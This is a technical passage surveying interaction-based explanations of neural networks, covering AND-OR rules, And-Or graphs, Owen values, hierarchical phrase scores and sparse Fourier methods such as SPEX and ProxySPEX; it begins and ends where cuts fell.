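Their own remedy is to explain several networks at once and favour splits that give them the same rules. For each possible rule, the main penalty counts only the largest absolute weight across the networks, so a rule that one network already has adds little to the penalty when the others use it too. This makes the lists more stable, but agreement between the networks is then partly a product of the method.

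Shorter lists also lose some of the attractive properties of the AND weights. The weight of {take, it} depends on four outputs in the list of AND rules, but can depend on all of them in a mixed list, because the optimisation chooses the whole split together. Linearity also fails. For example, suppose one score adds 1 if a or b is present, another subtracts 1 if a is present, and a third subtracts 1 if b is present. The best list for each score has a single rule. The sum of the scores is −1 when both variables are present and 0 otherwise, so its best list is one AND rule, which appears in none of the three lists.

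Every exact list of AND and OR rules gives the same Shapley values. When variables appear in random order, an OR rule adds its weight as soon as the first of its members appears. Each member is equally likely to be first, so the members share the weight equally, just as they do for an AND rule. Someone who wants only a fair division of the score can therefore use any exact list.

### Does the network compute the shortest list?

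A list's brevity is some evidence about the network when the list is far shorter than every alternative. If a single OR rule replaces 1,023 AND rules, the network almost certainly treats those ten words as interchangeable on the masked inputs, which is hard to see from the long list. Like the AND rules, though, the OR rule describes the network's outputs and doesn't show how the network computes them.

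The earlier example of a majority vote among three variables shows the difference. Its AND list has weights of 1 for each pair and −2 for the triple, and its OR list has exactly the same weights on the same sets. Both have a total absolute weight of 5, and no mixture of AND and OR rules can do better. Yet a network can compute the vote by counting. If $k$ is the number of variables present, two hidden units are enough:

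$$\max(0, k-1) - \max(0, k-2).$$

No step in this calculation is specific to any one pair. If we allowed rules such as "at least two of these three", one rule would describe the vote, so which list is shortest depends on the kinds of rule we allow. All of these descriptions agree on every masked input, so masking can't show which one resembles the network's computation. We would have to look inside the network to find out.

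Zhang and colleagues concede much of this in their discussion. They write that AND-OR interactions are "not the only possible representation" of a network's inference patterns, and that their method projects whatever patterns the network has onto this particular kind of rule. They add that the explanation is not fully equivalent to the function that the network models. Elsewhere they suggest that AND and OR rules can be regarded as "primitive inference patterns encoded by the ANN" (artificial neural network). The claim about projection is easier to defend, because any function can be projected this way, including the vote that two hidden units compute by counting.

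## Arranging the rules in a hierarchy

Even a shortened list can contain dozens of rules, many of which repeat the same words. A hierarchy can define a repeated combination once and reuse it. Ren and colleagues build their hierarchy after computing all the weights, so the groups can't affect the weights. Other methods choose the groups before computing anything or form them while computing scores, so the groups affect the resulting scores.

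### The And-Or graph

Ren and colleagues call their hierarchy an And-Or graph. It is the causal graph of variables, rules and score described earlier, with extra nodes between the variables and the rules for groups of variables that several rules share. A group or rule node is on only if all of its children are on:

$$C_S = \prod_{m \in \text{Child}(S)} C_m,$$

where $C_m$ is 1 if node $m$ is on and 0 otherwise.

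For the three-input example, the simplest graph has nodes for a, b and c, three rule nodes with weights 1, 2 and 3, and a node for the sum. Both {b, c} and {a, b, c} contain b and c, so one can add a group node, bc. The rule {b, c} then has bc as its only child, and {a, b, c} has children a and bc. Masking b switches off bc, which switches off both rules and lowers the score from 6 to 1, as before.

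The "Or" in "And-Or graph" is misleading because the top node adds weights, whereas an OR would indicate only whether at least one rule is on. Ren and colleagues call this node a noisy OR, but their other name for the structure, "And-Sum", is more accurate. The graph contains none of the OR rules that later work added to the list.

### Choosing the groups

Ren and colleagues use the minimum description length principle to decide which groups get a node. Under this principle, a description consists of a dictionary and a text written with it, and the best description has the smallest total length. An abbreviation is worth defining if it appears in the text often enough. Here the dictionary is the set $M$ of variables and groups, and the text is the list of salient rules.

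Each node $m$ in $M$ gets a count, which is the total absolute weight of the rules that contain it directly. Dividing by the sum of all the counts gives a probability $p(m)$. If $Z$ is the total absolute weight of the rules, the two costs are

$$L(M) = -\frac{10}{Z} \sum_{m \in M} p(m) \log p(m), \qquad L_M(g) = -\sum_{S} \frac{|I(S)|}{Z} \sum_{m \in S} \log p(m).$$

The first term covers the dictionary and grows with the variety of nodes in use. The second is the average length of a rule, weighted toward strong rules, in a code that gives common nodes short names. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

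In the three-input example, a belongs to rules with weights 1 and 3, so its count is 4, while b and c have counts of 5 each. Their probabilities are 4/14, 5/14 and 5/14. The dictionary takes 1.822 nats and the rules take 2.551, for a total of 4.373.

With the node bc, the rules are a, bc, and a with bc. The count of a is still 4, and the count of bc is 5. No rule contains b or c directly, so their counts are zero. The costs fall to 1.145 and 1.030, a total of 2.175.

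This saving depends on the zero counts. The algorithm rewrites the rules after adding each group, and *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* counts a node only in the salient rules that have it as a child. The description length therefore doesn't include recording that bc stands for b and c. If b and c kept their counts of 5 because rules with a total weight of 5 still depend on them, the description length would be 4.455 nats. That is more than without the group, so the search would not create it.

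The search is greedy:

1. Start with a dictionary that contains only the variables.
2. For each possible group, rewrite the rules with it and compute the change in total cost, divided by the number of variables in the group.
3. Add the group with the largest reduction per variable.
4. Repeat until no group lowers the cost, or until the best one appears in only one rule.

The first round for the small network has these results:

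| Group added | Total cost in nats | Change per variable |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4.37 | – |
| {b, c} | 2.18 | −1.10 |
| {a, b} or {a, c} | 4.34 | −0.02 |
| {a, b, c} | 3.96 | −0.14 |

The search chooses {b, c}. In the next round, a single node for {a, b, c} would raise the cost to 2.70, so the search stops. The last stopping condition is necessary because, as the table shows, turning the whole rule {a, b, c} into one node would lower the initial cost even though no other rule could reuse that node.

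The formula has another weakness, which is easier to see after some algebra. Both costs are multiples of the same entropy $H = -\sum_m p(m) \log p(m)$, and the total is

$$L = H \left( \frac{10}{Z} + \bar{\ell} \right),$$

where $\bar{\ell}$ is the average number of nodes in a rule, again weighted by strength. Multiplying every score by 10 leaves $H$ and $\bar{\ell}$ alone but divides the first term in the brackets by 10. Suppose that a network has five rules of equal weight: x alone, y alone, and three rules that each combine x and y with a different third word. If each weight is 1, a node for {x, y} raises the cost from 5.84 to 6.00. If each weight is 10, the same node lowers the cost from 3.34 to 3.00. The scale of the score can thus decide whether the group exists.

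A lower cost also doesn't guarantee a simpler drawing. Connecting a pair of variables directly to the $k$ rules that contain it takes $2k$ lines. With a group node, it takes $k + 2$ lines, which is fewer only if $k$ is at least 3. In the small network, bc appears in two rules, so adding a group node halves the computed cost but leaves the graph with one more node and the same number of lines.

The axioms therefore justify the weights in the graph but not the choice of groups, which depends on a heuristic. The constant 10, the division by group size, the counting of nodes and the greedy search could all be different. A group node also has no weight of its own. If {b, c} had a weight of zero, b and c could still share a node because they appeared together in larger rules.

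### Graphs for sentences and digits

*Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* shows graphs for networks trained on two standard collections of English sentences. CoLA labels sentences as grammatically acceptable or not, and SST-2 labels film reviews as positive or negative. In each graph, the words run along the bottom, and colours show whether a rule raises or lowers the score. Highlighted lines, which the researchers call a parse graph, trace one rule down through its groups to its words.

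In the CoLA example, the network correctly accepted a sentence with a score of 5.94, and the retained rules explained 99.12% of the effects. For a positive film review with a score of 15.97, the figure was 95.80%. These percentages come from the ratio computed only on the full input, so they are little evidence about the predictions for masked sentences.

A graph for a handwritten 4 shows how the groups can overlap. The researchers divided the digit by hand into eight parts, $x_1$ to $x_8$, and the search created the groups $\{x_2, x_3\}$, $\{x_5, x_6\}$, $\{x_4, x_6\}$, $\{x_6, x_8\}$ and $\{x_1, x_2, x_3\}$. Because $x_6$ belongs to three of them, the graph isn't a tree in which each part has one place. Overlap can also give a rule more than one shortest form. For example, $\{x_4, x_5, x_6\}$ could be written as $x_4$ plus $\{x_5, x_6\}$, or as $x_5$ plus $\{x_4, x_6\}$.

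The researchers also use the graphs to diagnose mistakes. In one case, the network rejected a grammatical sentence in which the pair {John, placed} had a weight of −3.92. They conclude that the pair counted against the sentence regardless of its more complex structure.

Their other example is harder to interpret. The network accepted an ungrammatical sentence, and {she, was} had a weight of −4.28. The paper concludes that the network had wrongly learned to treat "she was" as a sign of bad grammar, but that rule would have pushed the network towards the right answer. The weight would explain the mistake if the score is the log odds of the true label, as Ren and colleagues define it for classification. The true label was "ungrammatical", so under that definition a negative weight means that "she was" made the sentence look more acceptable. Readers of a graph therefore need to know which class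 the score refers to.

### Groups chosen before attribution

In game theory, players sometimes belong to blocs before the game begins, as members of parliament belong to parties. In 1977, Guillermo Owen extended the Shapley value to this case. Instead of using all orders, the Owen value averages a player's contribution over only those in which the members of each group arrive together. For a variable $i$ in a group of $g$ variables, with $K$ groups in all, it is

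$$\phi_i^{\text{Owen}} = \sum_{T} \sum_{S} \frac{t!\,(K-t-1)!}{K!} \cdot \frac{s!\,(g-s-1)!}{g!}\, \bigl[ v(U_T \cup S \cup \{i\}) - v(U_T \cup S) \bigr].$$

Here $T$ runs over all sets of other groups, $t$ is the number of groups in $T$, and $U_T$ is the set of all variables in those groups. $S$ runs over all sets of other variables from $i$'s group, and $s$ is the number of variables in $S$.

Suppose the three-input example is divided into the groups {a} and {b, c}. Half the time, a comes first and adds 1, and b and c then add 5 together. The other half of the time, b and c come first and add 2, and a then adds 4. The Owen value of a is therefore $(1+4)/2 = 2.5$. The pair gets $(5+2)/2 = 3.5$, which b and c share equally because they are interchangeable, so each gets 1.75. Without the groups, each variable had a Shapley value of 2.

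The difference comes from the AND rule {a, b, c}, which has weight 3. The Owen value divides a rule's weight equally among the groups that have a member in it, then divides each group's share equally among those members. So a gets 1.5, and b and c get 0.75 each, whereas the Shapley value gives 1 to each of the three. The two methods divide the other two rules in the same way because each of those rules involves only one group.

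The result depends on groups that someone must choose in advance. With the groups {a, b} and {c}, the values for the same network would be 1.75, 1.75 and 2.5, and c would appear to matter most. Groups at the same level also can't overlap, so this method could not use the overlapping groups of the handwritten 4.

Owen values can reveal some differences that Shapley values miss, but like any attribution, they don't show which combinations of variables produced them. With the groups {a} and {b, c}, the earlier network in which each variable adds 2 has Owen values of 2, 2 and 2, while the network that needs all three variables has 3, 1.5 and 1.5. But a network in which a adds 2.5 by itself and b and c each add 1.75 has the same Owen values as the one with three AND rules.

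### O-Shap

Zhou, Xiao and Weng (2026), in *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation (O-Shap)*, apply Owen values to images. They keep Shapley's efficiency and linearity axioms but argue that symmetry and dummy don't suit pixels, and they replace both:

- *Group symmetry.* Two pixels in the same group get the same attribution if they make the same difference to the score. The axiom doesn't compare pixels from different groups.
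- *Group dummy.* If adding a whole group never changes the score, every pixel in it gets zero.

Their objection to the dummy axiom is that a filter in an image network may respond just as strongly when any one pixel disappears, provided its neighbours remain. They say the axiom would then give every pixel zero, although the region as a whole matters. But the axiom applies only to a pixel that makes no difference in any context, including those where its neighbours are absent. If every pixel in a region met that condition, removing them all, one at a time, would not change the score.

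The Owen value violates the replacement axiom, group dummy, although Zhou and colleagues say that their axioms single out this value. Suppose that a group contains two variables, one of which always adds 1 to the score while the other always subtracts 1. Adding the whole group never changes the score, so group dummy gives both variables zero, but their Owen values are +1 and −1. The usual characterisation of the Owen value keeps the dummy axiom for individual players and requires equal treatment of interchangeable groups.

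To build the groups, O-Shap finds edges in the image with Canny edge detection, a standard method, and treats each enclosed region as a segment. It then keeps one segment at a time, replaces the rest of the image with a mean value, and records the network's score. It merges adjacent segments with similar scores and repeats the process until the whole image is one segment, usually after four or five levels.

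Zhou and colleagues want the levels to be consistent, so that if the network recognises a dog in a small segment, it also recognises one in any larger segment that contains it. Their proof that the merging achieves this assumes that a merged segment's score is about the average of its parts' scores. Interactions break this assumption. In the small network, b and c each score 0 alone but 2 together. Two segments that each look like a dog could likewise score low together.

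They compared O-Shap with other methods on the ResNet50 network, using photographs for which people had outlined the objects. SHAP here treats pixels as separate variables, and h-SHAP is an earlier hierarchical method with fixed segments.

| Measure | SHAP | h-SHAP | O-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the object's outline | 0.278 | 0.225 | 0.338 |
| Energy-based pointing game | 0.566 | 0.478 | 0.569 |
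| Agreement with a box around the object | 0.615 | 0.494 | 0.471 |
| Seconds per image | 3.65 | 0.48 | 2.52 |

The pointing game measures how much of the attribution falls on the object. O-Shap did best on outlines, as one might expect from a method that starts with edges. It barely beat SHAP on the pointing game and did clearly worse on boxes. An explanation scores well on all three measures if it highlights the object that people marked, whether or not the network relied on that object. If a network recognises a boat mainly from the water around it, an accurate explanation would score poorly.

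The main attraction of a hierarchy is that it needs fewer masked inputs. For 50 variables, the Shapley value requires about $10^{15}$ evaluations of the network. Zhou and colleagues count 4,096 for a three-level hierarchy that splits the variables into 2 groups, each group into 5 smaller ones, and each of those into 5 variables. By the same formula, exact values for the 50,176 pixels of a 224 × 224 image would still need hundreds of millions of evaluations, so the method must use larger units or an approximation to run in 2.52 seconds per image.

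Their timings also don't support their claim that SHAP slows down exponentially as images grow while O-Shap slows down much less. As images grew from 32 × 32 to 256 × 256 pixels, SHAP's time rose from 1.64 to 4.19 seconds, while O-Shap's rose tenfold, from 0.32 to 3.19. O-Shap was faster at every size tested, but its advantage shrank. O-Shap did scale better with network size, since replacing an 18-layer network with a 101-layer one doubled SHAP's time but added only 8% to O-Shap's.

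### Groups that grow during attribution

An older family of methods scores phrases and builds the hierarchy from those scores. The first was agglomerative contextual decomposition (ACD), which Singh, Murdoch and Yu (2018) introduced in *Hierarchical interpretations for neural network predictions*. In their example, "not very good", the word "very" strengthens the positive word "good", and "not" then makes the whole phrase negative. A tree with a score at each node shows both steps.

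ACD can score any group of words by splitting each activation in the network into two parts, $\beta$, which comes from the group, and $\gamma$, which is the rest. Fixed formulas calculate both parts at each layer so that they always add up to the actual activation, and the final $\beta$ is the group's score. Unlike masking, this requires access to the network's internal calculations.

ACD builds the tree from the bottom up. It first scores every word and selects those whose scores are close to the highest. It extends each selected word by one neighbour and ranks the new phrases by how much the extension changed the score. It then selects the best phrases, extends them, and repeats this until it has covered the sentence. For images, it starts with small patches and adds adjacent ones.

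Singh and colleagues used such trees to find the step at which a prediction went wrong. In one film review, a network correctly scored "a great ensemble cast" as positive and a longer phrase, about failing to lift the film "out of the ordinary", as negative. It then wrongly scored the two phrases together as positive. In another case, an image network that predicted "puck" relied partly on a hockey player's skates.

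They also tested whether the explanations help people. *Interpreting and improving deep-learning models with reality checks*, a 2021 overview of this work, describes how 11 people saw explanations from two networks and had to pick the more accurate one. The researchers made the worse network by shuffling some of the better one's weights. For photographs, this lowered accuracy from 42.8% to 32.3%. People beat random guessing on the photographs only when they used ACD. This is good evidence that the trees are useful, but people could pick the better network even if the individual scores were incorrect.

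Jin and colleagues proposed two requirements that a phrase score must meet before such a tree can show how words combine. The first is non-additivity, which means that the score of a phrase should not simply be the sum of its words' scores, because the difference between the two shows an interaction. The second is context independence, which means that a phrase must have the same score whatever words surround it, because measuring what two phrases gain by joining requires knowing the score of each without the other.

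ACD fails the second requirement because of how it divides a layer's constant term, the bias. It gives the phrase a share proportional to the phrase's part of the incoming signal. Suppose the bias is 1 and the phrase contributes 2. If the other words also contribute 2, the phrase gets half of the bias, for a total of 2.5. If they contribute 6, it gets a quarter, for a total of 2.25, although the phrase hasn't changed.

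Simply masking a phrase in its original sentence has the same fault. In a sentence that contains "not interesting", masking "interesting" makes the sentence less negative, so the word gets a negative score. Sampling and Occlusion, one of the two methods that Jin and colleagues propose, averages over different contexts:

1. Remove the $N$ words around the phrase.
2. Fill the gap with words drawn from a language model, which predicts what could plausibly stand there.
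3. Record how much the network's score changes when padding replaces the phrase.
4. Repeat with other draws and average the changes.

Their other method, Sampling and Contextual Decomposition, applies the same averaging at each activation function inside the network. Jin and colleagues then arrange the phrases using the same kind of clustering as ACD. In their tests on sentiment and relations between entities, both methods outperformed earlier ones, according to automatic measures and human judges.

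The resulting scores are only partly independent of context, because words further away than $N$ stay in place and the language model conditions on the phrase when it fills the gap. This can understate the interaction between words in common expressions. Suppose that "take it easy" has an AND rule of weight 2 and nothing else affects the score. If the language model puts "easy" after "take it" a quarter of the time, "take it" scores 0.5. If it puts "take it" before "easy" equally often, "easy" also scores 0.5. The whole phrase scores 2, so the apparent gain from combining its parts is 1, half of the true interaction.

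These trees also contain only unbroken phrases. If a network responds to "not" and "good" together when three words separate them, the tree can't group the two without including those three words. *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022) contrasts ACD with HEDGE, a 2020 method that works in the opposite direction, dividing the text into smaller and smaller parts. Working from the top down doesn't remove the restriction if the parts are still phrases. The rules in an And-Or graph, by contrast, can join words from anywhere in the sentence.

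Of these hierarchies, only the And-Or graph consists of logical rules, from which a reader can calculate the output for a masked sentence. An Owen value gives a variable's share of the score, and the trees of Singh and Jin give the importance of a phrase. Jin and colleagues collect high-scoring phrases as "classification patterns", but the scores don't add up to the network's output, and aren't meant to, given the requirement of non-additivity.

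*Hierarchical Symbolic Reasoning in Hyperbolic Space for Deep Discriminative Models* (2022) derives rules and a hierarchy without starting from attribution. It converts a network's internal features into a limited set of symbols and trains a further component to arrange them in a tree, from specific to abstract. The rules come from paths through the tree and can describe an image at several levels of abstraction, which groups of pixels or words can't do. However, the rules are distilled, so no axiom determines which ones the tree should contain.

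## Computing the rules when there are many inputs

Each exact list of rules so far has required running the network on all $2^n$ masked inputs. At 100 runs a second, ten variables (1,024 runs) take about ten seconds, 20 variables (about a million runs) take about three hours, and 30 variables (more than a billion runs) take about four months. The arithmetic that follows is much faster. With ten variables, computing all 1,024 AND weights takes only 5,120 subtractions.

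Computing only low-order rules still leaves many masked inputs to evaluate. The exact AND weights up to order 3 depend on every masked input that keeps at most three words. There are 166,751 of these for a 100-word text and about 167 million for a 1,000-word text.

### Choosing ten variables

The Shanghai group has mostly kept $n$ close to ten. Zhang and colleagues explained ten patches of each image, ten words or phrases of each prompt and nine regions of each point cloud. To compare rules across inputs, they used labelled parts, such as the seat and front wheel of a motorbike.

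The three-input example shows what such choices can hide. Suppose that there is only enough computing time to handle two variables. Leaving a in place and masking only b and c gives the pair a weight of 5, which hides the fact that the pair adds only 2 without a. Merging b and c into one variable instead gives 1 for a, 2 for the merged variable and 3 for the two together. These weights are correct, but they no longer show that b does nothing without c. Merging also turns the rule of order 3 into a rule of order 2, so any statement about how many variables a network combines depends on how the variables are grouped.

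Labelled parts bring human categories into the explanation. One of the networks detected eyeglasses in photographs of faces, but the nine labelled parts were the forehead, two eyes, nose, two cheeks, mouth, chin and hair. Glasses overlap the eyes and the nose, so a rule involving those three parts could mean either that the network combines three facial features or that it detects one object lying across them.

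### Finding AND rules without trying every mask

If only a few rules have nonzero weights, most of the $2^n$ runs are redundant. An idea from group testing, developed in the 1940s to screen pooled blood samples, can help avoid them. Masking a group of variables lowers the score by the total weight of the AND rules that contain any member of the group, so one run can eliminate many rules at once.

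In the three-input example, masking a leaves a score of 2, so the rules without a add up to 2. Masking a and b leaves 0, and so does masking a and c. If weights never cancel out, the constant, {b} and {c} must all have weight 0, so {b, c} must have weight 2.

*Learning to Understand* (2024) uses this idea to design a fixed set of masks. Finding $K$ rules of order $t$ or less takes a number of runs that grows as $K t \log n$. On three real tasks with about 20 variables, few enough to list every AND weight, a few thousand of the roughly one million weights gave a nearly perfect match. But Kang, Butler and colleagues report in *SPEX* (2025) that the algorithm fails in practice because AND weights amplify small errors in the outputs.

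Erginbas, Kang and colleagues (2026) returned to the problem in *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials*, using masks that depend on earlier results. For $s$ rules with at most $d$ variables each, their faster algorithm needs on the order of $s\,d \log(n/d)$ runs. It assumes that all other weights are exactly zero and that no group of weights it has to separate sums to zero.

Synonyms violate the second assumption. In the earlier review with "funny", "witty" and "charming", where any one word adds the full effect, the four AND rules that contain "funny" have weights of +1, −1, −1 and +1. These sum to zero, so masking only "funny" doesn't change the output, and the algorithm would discard all four rules. Erginbas and colleagues tested the algorithm by reconstructing networks of logic gates and metabolic reactions, which are exactly sparse. A neural network would be a harder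 test because many of its rules have small but nonzero weights.

### Fourier coefficients

Kang and colleagues avoid the amplification by searching for a different set of numbers, the Fourier coefficients of the score:

$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n} \sum_{S \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(S).$$

Apart from the constant, each coefficient is half the difference between two averages: the mean score when an even number of the variables in $T$ are present, and the mean score when an odd number are. Every coefficient uses all the outputs, so independent errors tend to average out. The coefficients convert to AND weights by

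$$I(S) = (-2)^{|S|} \sum_{T \supseteq S} F(T).$$

For the three-input example, the two sets of numbers are:

| | none | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c | a, b, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier coefficient | 1.375 | −0.875 | −0.875 | −0.875 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.875 | −0.375 |
| AND weight | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |

For instance, the weight of {b, c} is $4 \times (0.875 - 0.375) = 2$. The three AND rules become eight Fourier coefficients. Erginbas and colleagues point out that a single AND rule on $d$ variables has $2^d$ Fourier coefficients, so a short list of rules stays short in Fourier form only if the rules involve few variables.

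*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) gives a similar formula for a list of only OR rules. The mixed list of AND and OR rules is still infeasible to compute for long inputs, because its optimisation adjusts a separate number for each of the $2^n$ masked inputs.

### How SPEX finds the large coefficients

SPEX, short for Spectral Explainer, treats the search as a problem of decoding a message from a noisy channel. It works as follows:

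1. Give each word a random code of $b$ bits, and make $2^b$ masks from these codes. Each mask selects some of the bit positions and keeps a word if its code has an odd number of ones there.
2. Run the network on these masks and compute the Fourier transform of the scores. Each result is the sum of a random share of the full set of coefficients. If few coefficients are large, many of these sums contain only one large coefficient.
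3. Repeat the runs with certain words flipped from kept to masked or the reverse. A coefficient changes sign if the flipped words include an odd number of its own. For {never, fails}, flipping only "never" reverses the sign, and flipping both words leaves it alone.
4. Use the pattern of signs to identify the words. The flips come from a BCH code, an error-correcting code from digital communications, so a few wrong signs need not prevent this.
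5. Subtract each identified coefficient from every sum that contains it. This may leave other sums with only one large coefficient, so decode again until nothing new appears.

Kang and colleagues set the code to correct five errors, but each word in the set uses up one of the five. The basic decoder is therefore guaranteed to identify a set of three words even if two signs are wrong, but a set of five only if every sign is right.

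The SPEX experiments used three independent sets of codes with $b = 8$. For inputs of 974 to 1,992 words, each set of 256 masks appears once unflipped and 55 times flipped, for a total of $3 \times 256 \times 56 = 43{,}008$ runs. The same settings require 16,128 masks for 8 to 11 variables, although 11 variables have only 2,048 possible masked inputs. SPEX therefore saves runs only with about 15 or more variables.

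The table shows how much of the variance each explanation accounts for in the network's scores on random masked inputs. The last column gives the best result from methods that assign one number to each variable. DROP and HotpotQA are collections of questions about passages of text.

| Task | Length | SPEX | One number per variable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Film reviews | 128–255 words | 0.82 | 0.63 |
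| Film reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 |

The main advantage of SPEX is that it can handle long inputs. On HotpotQA inputs of 32 to 63 sentences, an index that lists every pair did slightly better than SPEX, at 0.59 against 0.57, but listing every pair takes too much computation for longer inputs. For the longest reviews, SPEX found an average of only 82 coefficients, fewer than the number of words, and left 29% of the variance unexplained.

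In one HotpotQA example with 128 sentences, SPEX's strongest interaction of order 3 contained exactly the three sentences that people had marked as necessary for the answer. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that such annotations are flat lists, which don't show how the marked items combine. It also notes that SPEX has been tried on only a few data sets.

### ProxySPEX and the hierarchy of coefficients

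Running a large language model tens of thousands of times takes a lot of compute. Butler and colleagues reduced the number of runs by using another regularity. When a set of variables has a large coefficient, the sets formed by deleting one of its variables usually do too. They checked this on the largest coefficients that SPEX had found for 20 samples from a sentiment task and an image-captioning task. The smaller sets also had coefficients among the largest consistently more than 80% of the time.

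The hierarchy of interactions they describe needn't be a hierarchy of AND rules. A network whose only rule is an AND of five words has 32 Fourier coefficients of equal size, one for each subset of those words. The rate would be 100%, even though there are no smaller AND rules.

The regularity helps the search either way, because a decision tree that has already split on one word can next split on a second word that matters when the first is present. ProxySPEX therefore runs the network on random masks and trains gradient-boosted trees, a sequence of small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, to predict the network's scores. It uses $\alpha\, n \log_2 n$ masks, with $\alpha$ between 2 and 8 in the main tests, or 9,216 to 36,864 masks for 512 words.

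ProxySPEX computes each tree's coefficients from its splits, starting at the leaves. At a split on word $i$, the coefficient for a set is the average of the two branches' coefficients for that set, and the coefficient for the same set with $i$ added is half their difference. ProxySPEX then sums the coefficients over all the trees and keeps the largest ones. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the trees' accuracy on both tasks.

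ProxySPEX reached the same accuracy as SPEX with about a tenth of the runs. Total time fell by less, about threefold for a small sentiment network and fivefold for CLIP, which compares images with text. The longest texts in these tests had 512 words. ProxySPEX's trees did badly on an artificial function with ten interactions of five variables each and no smaller interactions, because no single variable gave them a useful first split.

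Both accuracy tests use masks that hide each word with a probability of one half. Nearly all such masks leave between 450 and 550 words of a 1,000-word review, so the results are weak evidence of accuracy on the full review. Butler and colleagues also ran a test that starts from the full input and uses each explanation to pick the words whose removal would change the score most. Removing the words picked using ProxySPEX changed the score over 20% more than removing those picked using a regression with one weight per word.

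Besides parts of an input, the variables can be parts of the model or of its training data. One case study used 96 attention heads, components of a language model that combine information from different words. Another used the 50,000 images in a training set, with a trained network's margin on one test image as the score. It drew on 300,000 existing networks, each trained on half of the images, and found groups of near-duplicate images whose joint effect was less than the sum of their separate effects.

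### Reading AND rules from an approximation

Kang and colleagues say that generating AND rules from the recovered coefficients is straightforward. The formula is simple, but its factor $(-2)^{|S|}$ can turn a small error into a large one, which the Fourier coefficients avoided. Suppose that SPEX misses the coefficient of −0.375 for {a, b, c} in the three-input example. Every predicted score is then wrong by only 0.375, and the other coefficients still account for 96% of the variance. But the AND weight of {a, b, c} falls from 3 to 0, the weight of {b, c} rises from 2 to 3.5, and {a, b} and {a, c} each get 1.5 instead of 0.

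The converted weight is also an extrapolation to inputs unlike those SPEX queried. The AND weight of $S$ describes inputs in which all words outside $S$ are masked, but almost all the masks that SPEX queries for a long text keep about half of the words. It is safer to report $(-2)^{|S|}F(S)$, which is the Banzhaf interaction index, the average interaction of $S$ over all contexts. For {b, c} it is 3.5, the same as the Shapley interaction index.

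### Successors and the longest inputs

*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (Thies, Baniecki and colleagues, 2026) introduced ProxySHAP, which also trains trees but skips the Fourier step. Each leaf of a tree applies when certain variables are present and others are absent. For example, a leaf that predicts 2 when b is present and a is absent contributes an AND weight of +2 for {b} and −2 for {a, b}. Adding up such contributions gives any of the usual interaction indices. For a fixed set of variables, this takes time proportional to the size of the trees, whereas the time for the Fourier step can grow exponentially with their depth.

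These interactions still describe the trees rather than the network, so ProxySHAP can add a correction estimated from the trees' errors. For interactions up to order $k$, the variance of this correction can grow as $n^{k-1}$ divided by the number of runs. Thies and colleagues therefore recommend the correction mainly for fewer than 30 variables. For 1,000 variables, a useful correction to the triples would take far more than a million runs.

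Across 54 data sets, ProxySHAP estimated Shapley and Banzhaf interactions with lower error than ProxySPEX, and it worked with more than 1,000 variables. For large tables, however, the model being explained was made of trees, because the researchers could not compute the correct answers otherwise. This may favour an explainer made of trees, although ProxySHAP kept its advantage on other kinds of model. The experiments use shapiq, a software package for Shapley interactions, and the group has released a fast C++ version of its algorithm.

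Some uses need far fewer runs. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) uses SPEX with 100 to 500 queries to choose which interactions to include in a simpler model for tabular data. Rough estimates can be enough for this because the search only has to pick the right sets of columns.

The longest text inputs for these methods are still the film reviews of 1,024 to 2,047 words in the SPEX tests. The 50,000 training images are a much larger set of variables, but they aren't parts of a single input.

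### A network that contains its own rules

In *HarsanyiNet*, Chen, Lou and colleagues (2023) instead designed a network whose rules are easy to read. Each hidden unit depends only on a particular set of variables and outputs zero if any of them is masked, so each unit is an AND rule. The final score is a weighted sum of all the units' outputs, so the dividend of a set is the total weighted output of the units that depend on exactly that set.

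Each such unit takes input from selected units in earlier layers, called its children. It outputs a weighted sum of their outputs, or zero if any child is off or the sum is negative. Its set of variables is the union of its children's sets. The three-input example could have one unit for a, one for {b, c}, and a third that takes these two as children. A single run would give the weighted outputs 1, 2 and 3, and the Shapley values follow from these.

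An earlier design, ShapNet, also computes exact Shapley values in one run, but it allows interactions among only a few variables, usually up to four. HarsanyiNet has no such limit, and Chen and colleagues built versions for tables and images. HarsanyiNet can't have more rules than units, so a short list of rules is partly a product of the design. An engineer can point to the units that compute the rules, which isn't possible for the rule nodes in the causal graph of an ordinary network.

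These advantages apply only to a HarsanyiNet. A hospital that already uses another network to read scans would have to replace it, or train a HarsanyiNet to imitate it. The rules would then describe the imitator rather than the original network, which is the same problem distillation has. The baseline is also built in, because the units must switch off at the baseline values. Someone who later wants to represent absence differently can't simply recompute the rules from the same units.

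## Rules proved to hold for every value of the other inputs

Every weighted rule so far comes from inputs in which each variable either keeps its original value or takes a baseline value. Researchers in automated reasoning consider all permitted values instead. They look for a set of variables whose values guarantee the network's predicted class whatever values the other variables take, and they use a solver to prove that guarantee.

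### Sufficient and minimal

Let $f(x)$ be the class that a network gives to an input $x$. A set $X$ of input variables is an abductive explanation of that class if it meets two requirements:

- *Sufficiency.* Every permitted input $y$ that has the same values as $x$ on $X$ gets the same class: if $y_i = x_i$ for all $i \in X$, then $f(y) = f(x)$.
- *Minimality.* No smaller set inside $X$ is sufficient.

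*Axiomatic Aggregations of Abductive Explanations* (Biradar, Izza and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a model that approves a loan if the applicant is over 20 and wants it for education, or has a credit score above 700, or has more than 50,000 in the bank. A 30-year-old applicant wants an education loan and has a credit score of 750 and a balance of 60,000. The approval has three abductive explanations, {age, purpose}, {credit score} and {bank balance}. The first is minimal because neither age nor purpose is enough alone, although the other two are smaller.

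### Asking a solver

Alexey Ignatiev, Nina Narodytska and Joao Marques-Silva showed in 2019 how to compute such explanations for neural networks. As Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha (2026) describe in *Slice and Explain*, the method works as follows:

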